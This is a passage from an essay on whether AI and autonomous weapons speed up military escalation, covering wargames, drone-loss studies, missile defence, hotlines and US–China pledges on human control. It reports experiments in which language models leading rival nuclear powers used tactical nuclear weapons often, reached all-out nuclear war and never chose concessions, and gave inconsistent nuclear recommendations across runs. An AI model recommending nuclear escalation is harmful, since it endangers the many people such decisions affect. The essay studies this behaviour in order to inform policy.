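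RAND's exploratory report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) is based partly on the best-known wargame about machine speed, which used human players. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, described a scenario in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous systems. Players could set their machines to different levels of autonomy and used those settings to signal resolve.

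In the game, the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". She and her colleagues had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring, but the fighting went on to kill people, and she said the first deaths changed the game completely. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

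The players' use of autonomy settings as signals is therefore worrying. A government may give its machines more freedom to fire as a warning, but doing so also takes decisions away from the people best able to recognise the other side's attempt to back down. The game is useful for identifying such problems, but it can't show how often they would occur, because it was a single game about a future that its designers had filled with autonomous weapons.

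In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the players with the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games, two models, or two copies of the same one, led rival nuclear powers through a crisis. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side whose choice was replaced was informed.

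At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and only once. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. The deadline was a final turn after which a loss would be permanent, and it didn't give the models less time to think. The result is therefore better evidence about leaders who are about to lose than about leaders with only seconds to decide. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two.

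In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single decisions instead of having them play out a crisis. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and put every question to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

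The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. This matters for Rodriguez's suggestion because a model that reasons as Petrov did on one run may not do so on the next. Some models also recommend a nuclear strike far less often if told to reason in Japanese, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

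Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in Payne's experiment, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. The newer version may be more cautious, but differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap. Payne's models were trying to win a long contest, and every game produced a winner, whereas Jensen and colleagues' models picked one answer from a short list.

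That list also left out the option most relevant here, asking for more information. In the escalation questions, a model could stay put, threaten force or use it, but it had no equivalent of Petrov's best move, which was to call the radar crews.

AI is not always more aggressive than people in such games. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the human team kept raising the stakes and signalling that it was willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively. But Jensen and colleagues cite another game about the United States and China in which the models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

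A real government has ministers who disagree and officers who may query an order. It has dealt with its opponent for decades, and its members could die if they get it wrong. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says that its main aim is not to claim that models mirror human leaders or states. Games with models are more direct evidence about what software might recommend to a leader, though only for the versions and instructions tested. So far they give good reason not to let a language model decide alone, but hardly any evidence about whether shorter deadlines make human leaders escalate.

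### Why a lost drone may not start a war

The evidence on drone losses is more reassuring. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

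In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether such restraint occurs because drones carry no crew. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a drone for four teams and a plane with four people on board for the other three. All three teams with the crewed plane recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did.

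Seven teams is a small sample, but the three that recommended strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance of this match would have been 1 in 35. A separate survey of military officers supported the result.

This is the best evidence against the idea that a clash between drones must lead to war. But each of these teams had half an hour to choose restraint, and an automatic system would not need that long to fire back. Programmers could build the same restraint into a swarm, for example by forbidding it to attack a crewed ship in response to the loss of a drone. In the sea boundary example, that rule would have kept B's drones from firing at A's ship.

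Governments may also take more risks with drones because no pilot can die. If encounters become ten times as frequent and each is a fifth as likely to escalate, the total risk doubles. CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* concludes that unmanned systems can make people either more or less careful about escalation.

### Defences that relieve the pressure

A fast, reliable defence can reduce the pressure to retaliate by preventing deaths. Suppose ten missiles approach a city and the defence has a 90% chance of stopping each one. The chance that it stops all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If better software raises the chance for each missile to 99%, the chance of stopping all ten rises to about 90%. A government that has lost nobody can more easily wait before deciding whether to retaliate.

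Something like this happened in April 2024, when Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of the 300 or so drones and missiles that Iran had launched. Israel responded several days later with a small strike. Nobody can know what it would have done if hundreds of people had died. Iran had also made its intentions fairly clear beforehand, which helped keep the response small.

Defences can have the opposite effect on a rival. A country that trusts its shield may be more willing to attack, and its rival may build more missiles or plan to fire sooner. Altmann and Sauer note that fear of accidental nuclear war was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences. The benefit is therefore clearest when a battery protects a city or a ship from a few missiles, and weakest when a shield is meant to stop an entire nuclear arsenal.

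Faster warning can also give leaders more time to decide. Scharre sees a legitimate case for automation in nuclear warning systems if it detects launches sooner and checks them more reliably. A leader who learns of a launch two minutes earlier has two more minutes to question whether the warning is real, as long as the decision isn't also made earlier.

### Buying time between governments

The best-known measure for buying time is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. It lets leaders say that a launch was an accident before the other side responds. The Kremlin said in November 2024 that the line wasn't in use, though Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin have since spoken by phone. The United States and China have hotlines too, but in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Even when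 both sides use a hotline, it is too slow for the first eight seconds of a clash between drone swarms.

Advance notice of missile tests reduces the number of alarms. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue giving notice. The agreement doesn't cover hypersonic cruise missiles or shorter-range gliders, so it leaves out many of the weapons that are hardest to interpret. China told the United States about a long-range test over the Pacific in 2024, but the two countries have no comparable agreement.

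According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this point in November 2024, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes. Such a pledge rules out the worst form of automation, but it doesn't give the people deciding any more time or govern the software that prepares their warnings and lists of options.

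Trump and Xi went further in November 2026, agreeing at their meeting in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Two months earlier, at the White House, Xi had urged safeguards and Trump had resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). Eight days after Bessent's remarks, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

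Because "always" allows no exceptions, the effect of the understanding depends on what "involved" means. If it means approving each shot, the understanding would rule out AI in the automatic modes that defend ships from missiles. If it means that a person switched the system on, the understanding would allow almost any system, including the two swarms at the sea boundary.

Rules for everyday encounters may be easier to agree on. Sixty countries have endorsed a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended in November without a firm commitment, the Associated Press reported. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also discusses a proposed "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 deal that set rules for American and Soviet warships operating near each other.

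According to Breaking Defense (2024), experts in a tabletop game run by the think tank CNAS and the Hoover Institution decided that the United States and its allies should follow safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels whether or not China did. They thought the rules would still reduce the risk of accidents and of escalation driven by algorithms.

Keeping opposing swarms a minimum distance apart is probably the simplest rule for giving people time to check an apparent attack. At 50 metres a second, a drone crosses 500 metres in ten seconds and 30 kilometres in ten minutes, which is long enough for an officer to look at a supposed rocket flame and call the other side. Altmann and Sauer doubt that states with swarms would agree to keep them apart, because they would lose too much military capability. Separation would also do little against missiles, since one flying at Mach 5 crosses 30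 kilometres in 19 seconds.
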